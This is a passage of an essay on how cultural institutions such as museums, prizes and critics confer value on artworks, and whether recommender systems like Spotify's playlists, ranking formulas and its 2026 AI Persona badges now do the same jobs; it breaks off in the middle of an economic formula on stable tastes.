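# AI recommenders and curators as institutions that shape what people value

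## How institutions give cultural works their value, and how recommenders rank them

A cultural institution is an organised body or practice, such as a publisher, museum, prize or circle of critics, whose decisions affect which works count as valuable. These institutions have long stood between the people who make books, pictures and music and their audiences. Recommender systems now do much of the same sorting. This software, used by Instagram, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify, predicts how a user will respond to items and orders what the user sees accordingly. More recently, people have begun to ask language models, the technology behind conversational AI systems, what to read or watch. How much has changed depends on what the older institutions did, which philosophers and sociologists have described in quite different ways.

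### Fountain and the artworld

In April 1917 the French artist Marcel Duchamp sent a porcelain urinal, titled *Fountain* and signed "R. Mutt", to an exhibition in New York. The organisers, the Society of Independent Artists, had no jury and had promised to show whatever a paying member submitted, but they rejected this piece. The photographer Alfred Stieglitz photographed it, a little magazine defended it, and the urinal went missing. Decades later Duchamp authorised replicas that look roughly like the urinal the organisers rejected, and museums bought them. In 2004 a poll of five hundred people from the British art world voted *Fountain* the most influential work of modern art.

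Older definitions of art are based on some property of the object itself, such as likeness to nature, the expression of feeling or a moving arrangement of line and colour. Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal, is hard to count as art under any of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art*, Duchamp chose an object that he thought had no aesthetic qualities, so its white glaze and curves don't help explain why it is art.

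The American philosopher Danto (1964), in *The Artworld*, took up the same puzzle through Andy Warhol's Brillo boxes, plywood boxes painted to look like supermarket cartons and stacked as they would be in a stockroom. They cost about two thousand times as much as the real cartons. Danto rejected the obvious explanations. The material cannot matter, because the Brillo company could make its cartons from plywood without turning them into art, and Warhol could use cardboard and still be making art. Handwork cannot matter either. A man who carved pebbles out of stone and titled the heap *Gravel Pile* might justify a high price by his labour, but that would not explain what made the heap art. Danto concluded that the difference between Warhol's boxes and the cartons is a theory of art, together with enough knowledge of recent New York painting to apply it. He called this atmosphere of theory and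 history the artworld.

One of his thought experiments shows how a theory could do this. Two painters decorate facing walls of a science library with frescoes titled *Newton's First Law* and *Newton's Third Law*. The frescoes look exactly alike, each a black horizontal line across a white ground. In the *First Law*, the line is the path of a lone particle through space that continues past the edges of the picture. In the *Third Law*, the line is where two masses press against each other, so the picture contains two solid blocks and ends where they end. Each reading determines how many parts the work has and which further readings make sense. An ordinary viewer who insists that he sees only black and white paint is right about what is visible but misses both works.

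Danto explains the history of painting in the same way. As long as critics held that art imitates nature, they could only see the post-impressionists as inept, hoaxers or mad. A new theory treated their canvases as real things in their own right, which made the canvases art and moved masks and weapons from anthropological museums into museums of fine art. Danto also reasoned that if critics recognise two relevant descriptions (representational or not, expressionist or not), four styles are possible, and that n such descriptions allow 2ⁿ. An exhibition that admits only representational work halves the number, but he thought this was a matter of "almost purely sociological interest" and that museums and connoisseurs were "makeweights". Later summaries, including that of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tend to describe his artworld as a set of galleries, critics, curators and schools,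 whereas his essay explains what makes something art almost entirely by theory and history.

### Conferred status, and the reasons for it

George Dickie put people and their roles at the centre. *La nouvelle théorie institutionnelle de l'art* (Dickie, 2009), the French version of a 1983 lecture on how his views had changed, quotes the definition of art he published in 1974. Under that definition, a work of art must be an artefact, and some person or group acting on behalf of the artworld must have conferred on it, in view of some of its aspects, the status of "candidate for appreciation".

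Dickie's definition separates art from everything else without implying that the art is good, since he wanted a theory that covered mediocre and worthless works as well as masterpieces. A work can be a candidate for appreciation even if nobody appreciates it. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a child who dips a tie in blue paint. The child lacks the standing to make the tie art, but the child's father, a museum curator, can do so by exhibiting it as outsider art.

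The British philosopher Richard Wollheim asked what the father's reasons would be. If he has good ones to give his colleagues, such as that the tie is expressive or makes an interesting point about painting, then those reasons already explain why the tie is art, and the museum's decision adds nothing. If he has no reasons, he acted on a whim, and it is hard to see why anyone should defer to him or to a system that runs on such decisions. In *Aestheticized Institutionalism and Wollheim's Dilemma*, Iseminger (2015), who defends an institutional theory, regards this dilemma as the most serious objection to such theories.

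Wollheim had asked, mockingly, where the artworld nominates its representatives and who records their decisions. Dickie answered that Wollheim had mistaken the kind of institution he meant. He thought it obvious that the artworld has no such offices, because it is a broad, informal practice. *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma* (Fokt, 2013) compares it to fashion, where people distinguish the well dressed from the badly dressed without any officials. This answers Wollheim's mockery but not the question about reasons.

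Monroe Beardsley, another philosopher of art, objected that a government or a university can authorise someone to act on its behalf, but an informal practice seems to have no authority to give. Dickie agreed, and stopped describing the status of art as conferred. In his later version, an object gains that status when someone makes it within the artworld or against its background. A work of art is any artefact of a kind that people make to show to an artworld public, meaning people prepared in some degree to understand what they see or hear. Duchamp used the urinal as a painter uses pigment, and the artefact is the urinal put to that use. Dickie thought that critics, curators and directors turn up in almost every society that has institutions of art, but that only the artist and the public are essential. His final theory therefore treats the people who decide what gets shown as optional, although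 most readers think of them as central to an institutional theory.

Dickie held that the new definition also escaped the dilemma. Fokt doubts this, and he seems to be right. An artist either has reasons to present her novel rather than her shopping list or has none, so the dilemma's two difficulties return.

Fokt's own repair is more promising. It borrows the philosopher Berys Gaut's list of ten features that count towards something's being art, among them beauty, expressiveness, originality, skill and intellectual challenge. No single feature is necessary, and various combinations are enough. On Fokt's account, curators and artists do have reasons, which are features like these, but the reasons get their force from the institution. Fokt argues that beauty counts, and the day of the week a work was made does not, because the members of an artworld believe so. Members of a different artworld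 might draw the line elsewhere.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three examples against Dickie. Judith Scott, an American artist, made her sculptures before anyone in the art world had noticed her. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, sing complex and expressive songs but have nothing resembling an artworld. American galleries began to honour quilts only in the 1970s, and to most people the galleries seem to have discovered something that was already true of quilts. A defender can answer that quilters had their own artworld, with standards and a public, and that museums were slow to respect it. That answer works fairly well for quilts but less well for someone working alone.

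Catharine Abell's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* summarises, holds that an art institution must exist because people believe it performs enough of the functions on Gaut's list, such as promoting beauty or posing intellectual challenges. By that test, a video platform that exists because its founders saw a market for advertising would not be an art institution, however much art it carried, but a public broadcaster's arts channel probably would be.

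Dickie's theory is about what counts as art and leaves open what counts as good. But Wollheim's dilemma applies to goodness with little adjustment, and there it bears directly on software. A prize jury prefers one novel to another, presumably for reasons. If the value of the jury's choice comes entirely from those reasons, any selector that tracked them equally well could replace the jury without loss. If some of the value comes from the jury's standing, because readers attend differently to a book that such people have chosen, a replacement would need that standing as well as good judgement.

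### What the sociologists added

The question Danto dismissed as sociological turned out to matter, partly because there are many artworlds. *That's Not Art* describes several that exist side by side and barely acknowledge one another. Contemporary-art critics want an idea behind a work, and by that standard most illustration is not art. Professional illustrators want skill and the artist's own hand, and at least one of them told Hertzmann that *Fountain* is not art either. When the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed *Unsupervised*, a wall-sized display that Refik Anadol generated with neural networks trained on the museum's collection, it drew crowds, but critics were scornful and one called it a lava lamp. The museum then acquired it, which in Hertzmann's view raised it from "not art" to "bad art". Harold Cohen, who had been writing programs that make pictures since the 1960s, never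 had trouble being accepted as an artist, because he had a prestigious fine-art education, showed in the right galleries and talked the way people in the fine-art world talk.

In *Art Worlds* (1982), the American sociologist Howard Becker, who acknowledged a debt to Dickie, defines an art world as the network of people whose cooperation, guided by shared conventions, produces the works that world is known for. Becker includes everyone who contributes. His opening example is the old groom whom the novelist Anthony Trollope paid an extra five pounds a year to wake him so he could write at half past five every morning. Instrument makers, printers, stagehands and ticket-sellers belong too, and artists who ignore what these people are set up to do have a harder time reaching an audience. The composer Charles Ives, for example, wrote music that the players of his day mostly could not or would not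 perform, and for decades hardly anyone heard it.

Distribution matters in Becker's account because people cannot admire works that never reach them. A sculpture too heavy for a museum's floor, or a piece of music too long for a concert, may be forgotten for reasons unrelated to its quality. Becker also reversed Danto's order of events, observing that new theories of art often come after an art world has accepted works the old theory could not explain, and serve to justify what people are already doing. Theory probably comes first in some cases and acceptance in others.

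Paul Hirsch's *Processing Fads and Fashions* (1972) studied book publishing, the record industry and film, whose companies stand between artists and the public. In these industries, far more people want to supply works than the public could take in, and no company can predict what will sell. The companies coped by sending scouts to find talent, by releasing many more titles than they expected to succeed and promoting only a few, and by courting reviewers and disc jockeys, whom Hirsch called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a person, organisation or system that decides which works reach an audience. A radio listener in 1970 chose freely among the records she heard, but the station had already rejected most of the year's releases. The companies had limited influence over gatekeepers, which is partly why a good review was valuable. Record companies tried to buy more influence through payola, the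 practice of secretly paying for airplay.

Before gatekeepers can accept or reject a work, someone must have sorted works into kinds. In *Classification in Art* (1987), Paul DiMaggio argued that people create and maintain genres, and that societies differ in how many genres they recognise, how steeply they rank them, how far their members agree on the scheme, and how strictly they enforce the boundaries. Genres also vary with who does the classifying. Businesses seeking large audiences tend to draw wide categories with loose boundaries, artists competing for one another's esteem tend to draw narrow ones, and state agencies classify for purposes of their own. The best-known case comes from DiMaggio's earlier research on Boston. In the middle of the nineteenth century, American museums showed paintings beside stuffed animals, and concert programmes mixed symphonies with popular tunes. Boston's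 wealthy families then founded the Museum of Fine Arts and the Boston Symphony Orchestra, and within a generation or so high art and entertainment had separate buildings, separate audiences and very unequal prestige.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu asked who profits from such rankings and where they get their power. He explained the profit through what he called cultural capital. *The Forms of Capital* (1986) distinguishes three kinds: the habits of mind and body that a person acquires slowly, mostly at home and at school; the books, pictures and instruments a person owns; and the diplomas that certify the rest. Like money, cultural capital passes from parents to children and buys advantages, but people mistake it for natural refinement. *Distinction* (1979) supported this argument with a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. People with more education and from higher-class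 families were more likely to like Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* and less likely to like *The Blue Danube*. The pattern has not held everywhere. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern found in 1996 that Americans with highbrow tastes were increasingly likely to enjoy popular genres too, so broad taste may have replaced exclusive taste as a sign of status. Their finding is still consistent with Bourdieu's broader claim that people learn from others how to appreciate culture.

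Some of the teaching happens outside schools. Bourdieu used the term "cultural intermediaries" for people in a growing group of occupations who present culture to a wider public, such as makers of arts programmes and critics at serious newspapers. They tell audiences what there is to like and how to appreciate it, including which words to use and what to compare it with.

Bourdieu used the ready-made to explain where this power comes from. In *The Production of Belief* (1977) he argued that an artist who multiplies the price of a manufactured object by signing it performs a kind of magic, which would fail without a circle of dealers, critics, collectors and fellow artists who believe in it. This is usually called consecration, the act by which a recognised authority marks a work or artist as having lasting worth. A prestigious publisher lends some of its reputation to an unknown writer. That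 reputation grows if the writer comes to matter, and shrinks if too many such bets fail. Consecration is often slow, and it can favour works that sell poorly. Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot* sold modestly for years before its reputation made it a steady seller. This answers Wollheim differently from any of the philosophers. The people who consecrate works sincerely believe their reasons, but those reasons persuade others because the people giving them have been believed before.

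### Four jobs

These accounts disagree about a good deal, and they describe different parts of the process. Between them they give a cultural institution four jobs.

- It selects. From all the works on offer it picks the few that will reach an audience, as Hirsch's publishers and disc jockeys did.
- It classifies. It puts works into kinds and ranks the kinds, as the founders of the Boston museum and orchestra did.
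- It confers status. Its choice marks a work as having worth, and other people treat the work differently afterwards. Prizes and permanent collections do this most openly.
- It trains taste. It gives people the knowledge and habits they need to enjoy works that would otherwise mean little to them, as teachers and good critics do.

A school syllabus does all four at once, but other institutions do only some of them. A late-night radio playlist selects works without conferring much status, while a lifetime-achievement award honors somebody whom other people selected decades ago. So a new institution may take over one of the jobs and leave the rest undone or to whoever did them before.

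### How a recommender ranks

Social media recommenders usually work in four stages, according to *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025), an article on whether feeds help or hinder people in being themselves. Brown's account follows a 2022 description by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray.

The first stage is moderation, in which the platform removes or flags items that break its rules. Next, in candidate generation, a fast, rough filter cuts the available items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. If there are one million items, the filter discards 1,999 of every 2,000, which is one reason some scholars call platforms the new gatekeepers. In the scoring stage, the system scores each remaining item, based mainly on how the user is likely to react. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. For instance, if the ten best-scoring posts all come from one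 person, the system may move some of them down for variety, usually because variety keeps people coming back.

The scores rest on predictions of engagement, which means measured behaviour such as plays, clicks, shares and viewing time, used as a stand-in for what people want. To predict it, the system looks at how similar users responded to similar items. Age, location and social connections can all contribute to the measure of similarity, but past behaviour counts for most. A formula then combines the predictions. The simplified version that Brown quotes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray is:

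Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user will stay on the item. The weights are illustrative. The first four terms are predictions about the user. The three subtracted terms are estimates of the chances that the item comes from a fake account, is poor-quality news or is clickbait. Real platforms include terms like these three, so they do not maximise engagement alone. Dwell time is the only term that is a duration, so its weight means little without a unit. An expected stay of twelve seconds adds 48 points if the system counts in seconds, which outweighs all the other terms, and 0.8 if it counts in minutes.

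Three of the terms are enough to show how the arithmetic behaves. Suppose the system has two items to rank for one user.

| | Like (× 1) | Comment (× 3) | Share (× 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Item B | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.66 |

Item B ranks first. The user is half as likely to like B as A and less than half as likely to comment on it, but is five times as likely to share it, and the formula gives a share ten times the weight of a like. With the same probabilities, A would overtake B if the weight on sharing fell below 4.75. A would also overtake B if the system put B's chance of being clickbait at 3 per cent and A's at zero, because the penalty would lower B's score by 0.30, to 0.36. Even if the predictions are excellent, the order depends on weights that somebody at the company chose. No amount of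 data about users could establish that a share is worth ten likes, because that is a judgement about what the feed is for.

This procedure clearly does one of the four jobs, selection, but its formula has no term for status. A prize or a rave review can affect the ranking only by making people more likely to click, so it counts as much as a striking thumbnail that raises clicks by the same amount. The formula also doesn't distinguish a user who is slowly learning to enjoy difficult music from one who let it play after leaving the room.

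A recommender also classifies works and people, but it derives its groupings from patterns that predict behaviour, and these need not match any genre or social category that a person would recognise. In 2018 Black subscribers to Netflix reported that the films it suggested seemed chosen to match their race. The company replied that it does not ask subscribers about race. On Brown's reading, the effect was unintended, because the system used whatever pattern in people's viewing predicted engagement, and in this case the pattern may have followed race. Such groupings are harder to challenge than a bookshop's. A novelist who objects to finding her book on the crime shelf can complain to the bookseller, but the groupings inside a recommender mostly have no names, and the engineers who run it rarely know what they are.

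## The view that platforms have become the gatekeepers

A common view is that platforms have taken over the jobs of publishers, disc jockeys and critics. Most of the evidence comes from music, where streaming services employ editors as well as running recommenders, and outsiders can track a playlist's follower count from day to day.

### Selection

Platforms can act as gatekeepers even when they let everyone in. The sociologist Michael Siciliano, who has studied YouTube creators and the companies that manage them, distinguishes hard gates, which exclude works, as a publisher does by rejecting a manuscript, from soft gates, which admit everyone but distribute attention unequally. Anyone can put a song on Spotify through a distributor, and no talent scout or radio programmer has to like it first. But streaming services receive more than 120,000 tracks a day, according to UNSW BusinessThink's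 *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand*, so a song that nobody recommends is almost as hard to stumble on as one that a record company turned down in 1970. It is still somewhat better off, because a musician with fans elsewhere can send them a link.

Daniel Ek, Spotify's founder, said in 2018 that recommendations by the company's algorithms and editors produced over 30 per cent of listening, and that this put Spotify "in control of the demand curve". Spotify later found that more than half of the first plays of an artist by a listener in October 2023 happened in playlists and sessions that its editors or software had put together. The company counts a first play once it reaches thirty seconds, so the figure includes many artists whom listeners heard once and forgot.

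Editors and software share the work of choosing songs. Spotify's staff call the mixture "algotorial", a word two Italian sociologists adopted after interviewing seventeen people in the music business in 2017 and 2018. When a song comes out, an editor decides whether it goes on a playlist such as New Music Friday, and how high. Software then tracks how many people play, skip, finish or save the song, and from the second week those numbers largely determine where it goes next. Editors go first partly because the software has no data on a new song until people have heard it. A curator at Google Play Music estimated that his choices were 10 per cent personal taste, 40 per cent the demands of the playlist's genre and 50 per cent suggestions from the company's software.

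The sociologists concluded that these curators have more power than the radio programmers before them, because they have more data and better tools. That doesn't quite follow, because an editor whose managers check skip rates every week may have less room to back a hunch than a disc jockey did. After talking with one Spotify playlist maker, the journalist Liz Pelly thought the editors were practically just helping the machine along. The company may have gained power while its curators lost it. It is hard to be sure, because most of the streaming services refused the researchers access, and only two of the seventeen interviewees were curators at such services.

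Pachali and Datta (2025), in *What Drives Demand for Playlists on Spotify?*, measured one part of this power. They followed 34,483 popular playlists run by professional curators, such as Spotify and the record labels, from October 2019 to March 2020. They had daily data on each playlist's follower count, its tracks and whether Spotify was featuring it on the app's search page. Spotify might tend to feature playlists that are already growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. They therefore used two-way fixed effects, which removes each playlist's usual level and anything that moved all playlists on the same day. They also used synthetic difference-in-differences, weighting the unfeatured playlists so that their earlier growth matched that of the featured ones and treating any later gap as the effect of being featured.

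A place on Spotify's search page raised a playlist's follower count by about 1 per cent, and adding a track by a major-label superstar raised it by about 0.5 per cent. For a playlist with 200,000 followers, that is about 2,000 more from the search page and about 1,000 more from the superstar. These are small, short-term effects, and someone who follows a playlist may never play it. But featuring a playlist costs Spotify next to nothing, whereas superstars are scarce and the labels control them. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, went further in its announcement of the study, *New Research* (2025), presenting it as confirmation that platforms now influence listening more than in the past. The data start in 2019, so they can't support a comparison with the days of record shops and radio.

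*Platform Power Struggle* (2024), by the economists Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, offers better evidence that Spotify chooses music rather than merely reflecting demand. As Spotify made room for more songs on its new-music playlists, independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38 per cent in late 2017 to 55 per cent in early 2020. Placement had a large causal effect on streams, and the major labels' share of Spotify's royalty payments fell over the same period. Spotify's playlists also promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success warranted, at least compared with playlists that the major labels ran. Experimentation may explain some of that gap, because anyone who tries out unknown songs will back more failures. But Spotify also had a commercial reason to depend less on the three companies that owned most of the music it needed, and people who call someone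 a gatekeeper usually mean a selector with its own interests.

According to UNSW BusinessThink, adding a song to a playlist can produce lasting demand or almost none, depending on how popular the playlist is, where the song sits on it and how well it fits the songs around it. A gatekeeper can get people to hear a song more easily than it can get them to return to it, which was also true of radio.

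### Classification

In *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms*, Airoldi (2021) found that YouTube's recommendations mostly led from one music video to others of the same genre. Starting from songs in the Italian digital charts, he used 2015 data to map 14,865 music videos and the 70,520 links between them, where a link runs from the video a user is watching to one that YouTube recommends beside it. Many sociologists had expected the internet to weaken the boundaries between genres by giving listeners easy access to nearly all recorded music, but Airoldi found little sign of this on YouTube.

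Some of that would happen by chance. Contemporary Italian pop made up 44 per cent of the videos from which recommendations started, classic Italian pop rock 38 per cent and Italian hip hop 9.4 per cent. If YouTube had ignored genre and recommended videos in those proportions, roughly a third of its links (0.44² + 0.38² + 0.094² ≈ 0.35) would still have stayed within one of these three genres. Airoldi found a much stronger pattern than that, among listeners as well as videos. Most of the 202,509 users in his data did not cross between genres, although crossing was more common for some genres than for others.

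Airoldi describes the result as a feedback loop, in which recommendations change behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations. The software offers more hip hop to listeners who stick to it, which makes it easier for them to keep doing so. A recommender's groupings need not match any genre, but this evidence suggests they often do. This only partly supports the gatekeeper view. Genres need constant upkeep, and YouTube's software evidently did some of it. But YouTube mostly followed distinctions that record labels, critics and audiences had already made, whereas the founders of Boston's museum and orchestra established one that had hardly existed before. Airoldi's maps also can't show how much of the pattern the software caused, since listeners might have kept to their genres without it, and they cover only one country in 2015, before YouTube rebuilt its recommender.

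The editors' work supports the view more firmly, because they do invent categories. The Google Play Music curator made about thirty new playlists a month, sorting songs by mood, season, festival and historical period as well as by genre. A playlist for a rainy afternoon can include a film score and a folk song that a record shop would have kept in separate sections. Paul DiMaggio expected businesses seeking large audiences to produce wide, loosely bounded categories like these.

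### Training taste

People learn to enjoy unfamiliar music partly by hearing it repeatedly and partly from someone who tells them what to listen for. Recommenders can play people a song many times, but until recently they explained almost nothing about it. Spotify has begun to add explanations, much as good radio presenters have always done. In Spotify's *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026), Charlie Hellman, the company's head of music, described videos in which its playlist editors explain why a song struck them and what stood out about the artist. He also announced SongDNA, a feature for tracing who worked on a song and what else they have made.

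Platforms may also train taste indirectly, by changing how musicians write songs. One of the Italian sociologists' interviewees said that songwriters had started putting the chorus at the beginning, because listeners who hear it in the first five seconds are less likely to skip, and skipped songs lose their places on playlists. Someone who grows up on such songs might find a two-minute introduction dull, but that is a guess, as the interviewee was talking about songwriters, not listeners.

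### Status, and the AI Personas

The scoring formula that Brown quotes has no term for a work's status. A platform could still confer status if other people treated its numbers as a sign of worth, and some do. A music promoter told the Italian sociologists that radio stations now ask for a song's Spotify figures before deciding whether to play it. Staff at Shazam, an app that identifies songs, said that BBC Radio 1 presenters used its data to choose artists, and festival organisers consulted the data too.

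Bourdieu argued that the state holds a kind of meta-capital, meaning power over what other kinds of capital are worth, as when it decides which diplomas qualify a person for which jobs. The British sociologist Nick Couldry extended the idea to the mass media, and Outi Lundahl extended it to recommenders in *Algorithmic Meta-Capital* (2022). Applied to music, the idea implies that Spotify can raise a song's standing without declaring it good, because radio stations, festivals and labels accept play counts as evidence when they hand out their own rewards. Record charts worked in a similar way decades ago, but the companies that compiled them did not also decide which records to put in front of customers. Spotify counts plays and also recommends songs, so its recommendations help produce the numbers that others treat as evidence of merit.

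On 11 August 2026 Spotify went further and announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that do not represent a real person. It had reason to worry, because in the summer of 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown had passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers acknowledged using AI to create the music and the band's image. Artists can apply the badge to their own profiles. Spotify's reviewers also look for profiles with photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with those above a certain audience size. They can attach a badge that reads "Likely AI Persona", which the artist may appeal, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*.

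The badge describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A human singer who uses AI to write or record can disclose it in a separate credit and remain eligible for recommendations as usual. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of both editorial and personalised playlists, unless the listener already follows such artists. Spotify said its programming aims at "elevating music from authentic artists building careers in music". Its separate "Verified by Spotify" mark, now on hundreds of thousands of profiles, indicates that a real human is behind the name.

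On 20 October Spotify reported that it had deleted more than 75 million tracks, removed over 50 million others from recommendations and badged thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). At 120,000 uploads a day, 50 million tracks is well over a year's supply. Spotify classed the tracks as "slop and spam", though headlines called them AI tracks. The tactics it said it hunts for include duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks, which people can produce without AI. Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) notes that many of the 50 million remain in the catalogue. In Siciliano's terms, Spotify used a hard gate on the 75 million and a soft gate on the 50 million. Other services have different rules. Deezer runs detection software and keeps fully AI-generated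 tracks out of its recommendations whatever the artist's profile looks like, and Tidal pays nothing for them.

The persona rule is the best example so far of a platform doing something that resembles conferring status. The rule does not depend on engagement, so a persona is ineligible even if people finish, save and share its songs, while a human artist with worse numbers remains eligible. Spotify is deciding who counts as a musician for its purposes, which is close to what George Dickie thought an artworld does. Still, the rule works mainly by withholding verification, which only confirms that an artist exists. Verification is more like a museum certifying who made a drawing than adding the drawing to its permanent collection.

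Critics accuse Spotify of protecting its suppliers. Geudens (2026), in the opinion piece *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, argues that the exclusion "protects a production class instead of listener taste". In his view, a label is enough if listeners dislike being fooled, and if the music is bad, they will skip it and the recommender will rarely recommend it. He cites a survey of 9,000 people for Deezer in which 97 per cent failed to tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test and 80 per cent wanted labels. He accepts the demand for labels as a case for transparency, but not as evidence that people dislike the music when they hear it. Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* points out that Paul McCartney and Randy Travis are unlikely to get a badge, although both have released music made with AI.

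One reply to Geudens is that people often care who made a thing even when they can't tell by looking, which is why a perfect forgery sells for less than the original. The other is that mass uploads would burden listeners. A recommender identifies bad songs by playing them to people, and when one person can upload ten thousand songs in an afternoon, listeners would have to sit through a great many of them. That justifies strict measures against mass uploads, but it does much less to justify shutting out an accurately labelled persona with a single album. On this narrower point Geudens seems to be right. The complaint about deception supports the label, but the exclusion rests on Spotify's wish to favour people who are building careers. Galleries and publishers have had such loyalties too, so if anything the charge makes Spotify look more like an old cultural institution.

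### Exposure without consecration

Opponents of this view accept that platforms have great power over what people come across, but deny that this amounts to consecration in Bourdieu's sense. A critic who praises a novel says what is good about it, and readers can check that claim against the book, dispute it or repeat it to friends. A feed ranks a song third without giving any reasons that listeners could assess. Wollheim thought that no one had to defer to an artworld without reasons, and his objection applies more strongly to software whose reasons, if it has any, are predictions about the listener.

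A personalised ranking also has no shared audience. When a novel wins the Booker Prize, readers know it has won and know that other readers know, so a bookseller can build a display around it and a teacher can expect the class to have heard of it. When Spotify recommends a song to a listener, she doesn't know whether it recommended the same song to anyone else. Hellman, Spotify's head of music, makes a similar point in favour of his own editors, writing that their playlists "reflect human expert opinion" and give artists and fans "a common cultural reference point" in a world of highly individualised listening. He had an interest in saying so, since he was promoting those playlists to artists, but he would have had little reason to stress this if personalised feeds already gave people such a reference point.

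Research on YouTube suggests that success with general audiences doesn't guarantee professional esteem, or the reverse. In *Kingdom or fandom?*, Malik, Rathee and colleagues (2025) used YouTube data and interviews to study creators nominated for the Streamy Awards, which honour online video. Recommendations let these creators reach audiences who want something new without passing a traditional gatekeeper, but novel work often still needs professionals to sort it and vouch for it. According to the paper's summary, general audiences preferred novel videos that were easy to curate, while professionals tended to overlook novel work when curating it was easy. Everyone in the sample had already been nominated, so the study doesn't cover the far larger number of creators whom no professional ever noticed. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the view that having a large audience through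 recommendations is the same as having status.

These objections apply more strongly to the personalised feed than to the big editorial playlists. In 2017 RapCaviar, Spotify's main hip-hop playlist, had about 8.3 million followers, who largely knew what it was and that other fans were watching it. Larry Miller, who headed the music business programme at New York University's Steinhardt School, called its editor, Tuma Basa, the most important gatekeeper in the music business. Basa gave few public reasons for his choices, but neither do radio programmers. A place near the top of RapCaviar may well have been a sign to other people in hip hop that an artist mattered, which a place in a million separate feeds could not be.

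### The people behind the algorithm

Basa's job points to another difficulty with versions of the gatekeeper view that treat "the algorithm" as the gatekeeper. By 2017 Spotify employed about 150 playlist editors, and streaming services had hired many of their editors from radio, record labels and music magazines. Managers at Google Play Music told editors in planning meetings to give engagement the most weight. Spotify's reviewers decide which profiles look like AI Personas, and its executives decided what should happen to those profiles. Even Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist that Spotify describes as fully algorithmic, drew partly on software that read hundreds of music blogs and reviews, so critics influenced it without knowing. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who spent years among the people who build music recommenders, argues that an algorithm in use is never a sealed box, because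 many people keep adjusting it.

This is evidence against the idea that software has replaced human judgement. It does little to weaken the claim that platforms are gatekeepers, since people also made the decisions at record companies and radio stations. It may even strengthen that claim, because an artist whom Spotify drops from its recommendations has been excluded by a policy that somebody wrote and could be asked to defend. The decision is less visible now than in 1970, when a band whose record a station refused to play usually knew who was responsible.

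### How to tell exposure from status

The disagreement over status is partly about words, but some of it can be tested. The playlist studies don't settle it because they measured only exposure. Pachali and Datta counted followers, and Aguiar and colleagues measured streams. The next step would be to test whether artists whom Spotify's editors chose later receive more reviews, festival bookings and prizes than similar artists whom the editors considered and narrowly left out. Spotify could identify those near misses from its own records, but outsiders would have to approximate them, for instance with songs from the same week that had similar early numbers.

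A positive result would still be ambiguous, because critics and juries hear popular songs too. A better test would compare artists who reached audiences of the same size through editorial playlists, personalised feeds, touring or a viral clip. If the playlisted artists drew more reviews and prizes than the others, that would suggest the editors' choice had an influence beyond exposure, while no difference would suggest the playlist only helped them be heard. Recognition that lasted would also be evidence of more than exposure, which tends to fade when a song leaves the playlist. *Waiting for Godot*, by contrast, kept gaining readers long after its modest first sales. Spotify's best-known playlists are little more than a decade old, so researchers can already study reviews and prizes, but it is too early to tell whether playlisted music will enter the canon.

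An experiment could answer the question faster. Researchers could play everyone the same song, tell some listeners that RapCaviar had chosen it and others that a feed had picked it for them, and ask how good it is. Everyone would have had the same exposure, so any difference between the groups' ratings would come from what they were told about how the song was chosen.

Spotify's persona policy has accidentally created a rough version of this. Listeners who already followed an AI Persona can still get its songs in their recommendations, but since September many of them have seen a badge beside its name. Spotify has the data to check whether these listeners now skip songs they used to finish. If they do, the badge is the most likely explanation.

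## The view that recommenders serve tastes people already have

Many economists see recommenders mainly as a way to help people who have too much to choose from. Netflix offers its American subscribers about 7,000 films and series. Someone who spent one minute on each would need almost five days, and would still be unsure which ones she would enjoy, because people mostly find out how much they like a film by watching it. A recommender that predicts her reaction saves her most of the search. On this view, recommenders enable preference discovery, in which a person discovers, or the system detects, a taste the person already had. Platforms could still be powerful gatekeepers, but their power would be less worrying if they mostly used it to show people what those people would have chosen with unlimited time.

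Bestseller lists and star ratings also save people time, but they work best where people agree. A horror fan learns little from an average score that includes ratings from people who hate horror. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto tested ratings in a large online experiment (*Beyond the Stars*, 2025). Ratings steered consumers towards the better product and left them better off when they agreed on which product that was. When tastes differed, algorithmic recommendations improved the match between people and products, but ordinary ratings did not.

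### Stable tastes

The theory behind this view predates recommender software. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, defined broadly to include the value of time and skill.

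Music looks like a counterexample. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that people don't want concerts or records for their own sake. They want music appreciation, which they produce for themselves:

M = M(t, S)

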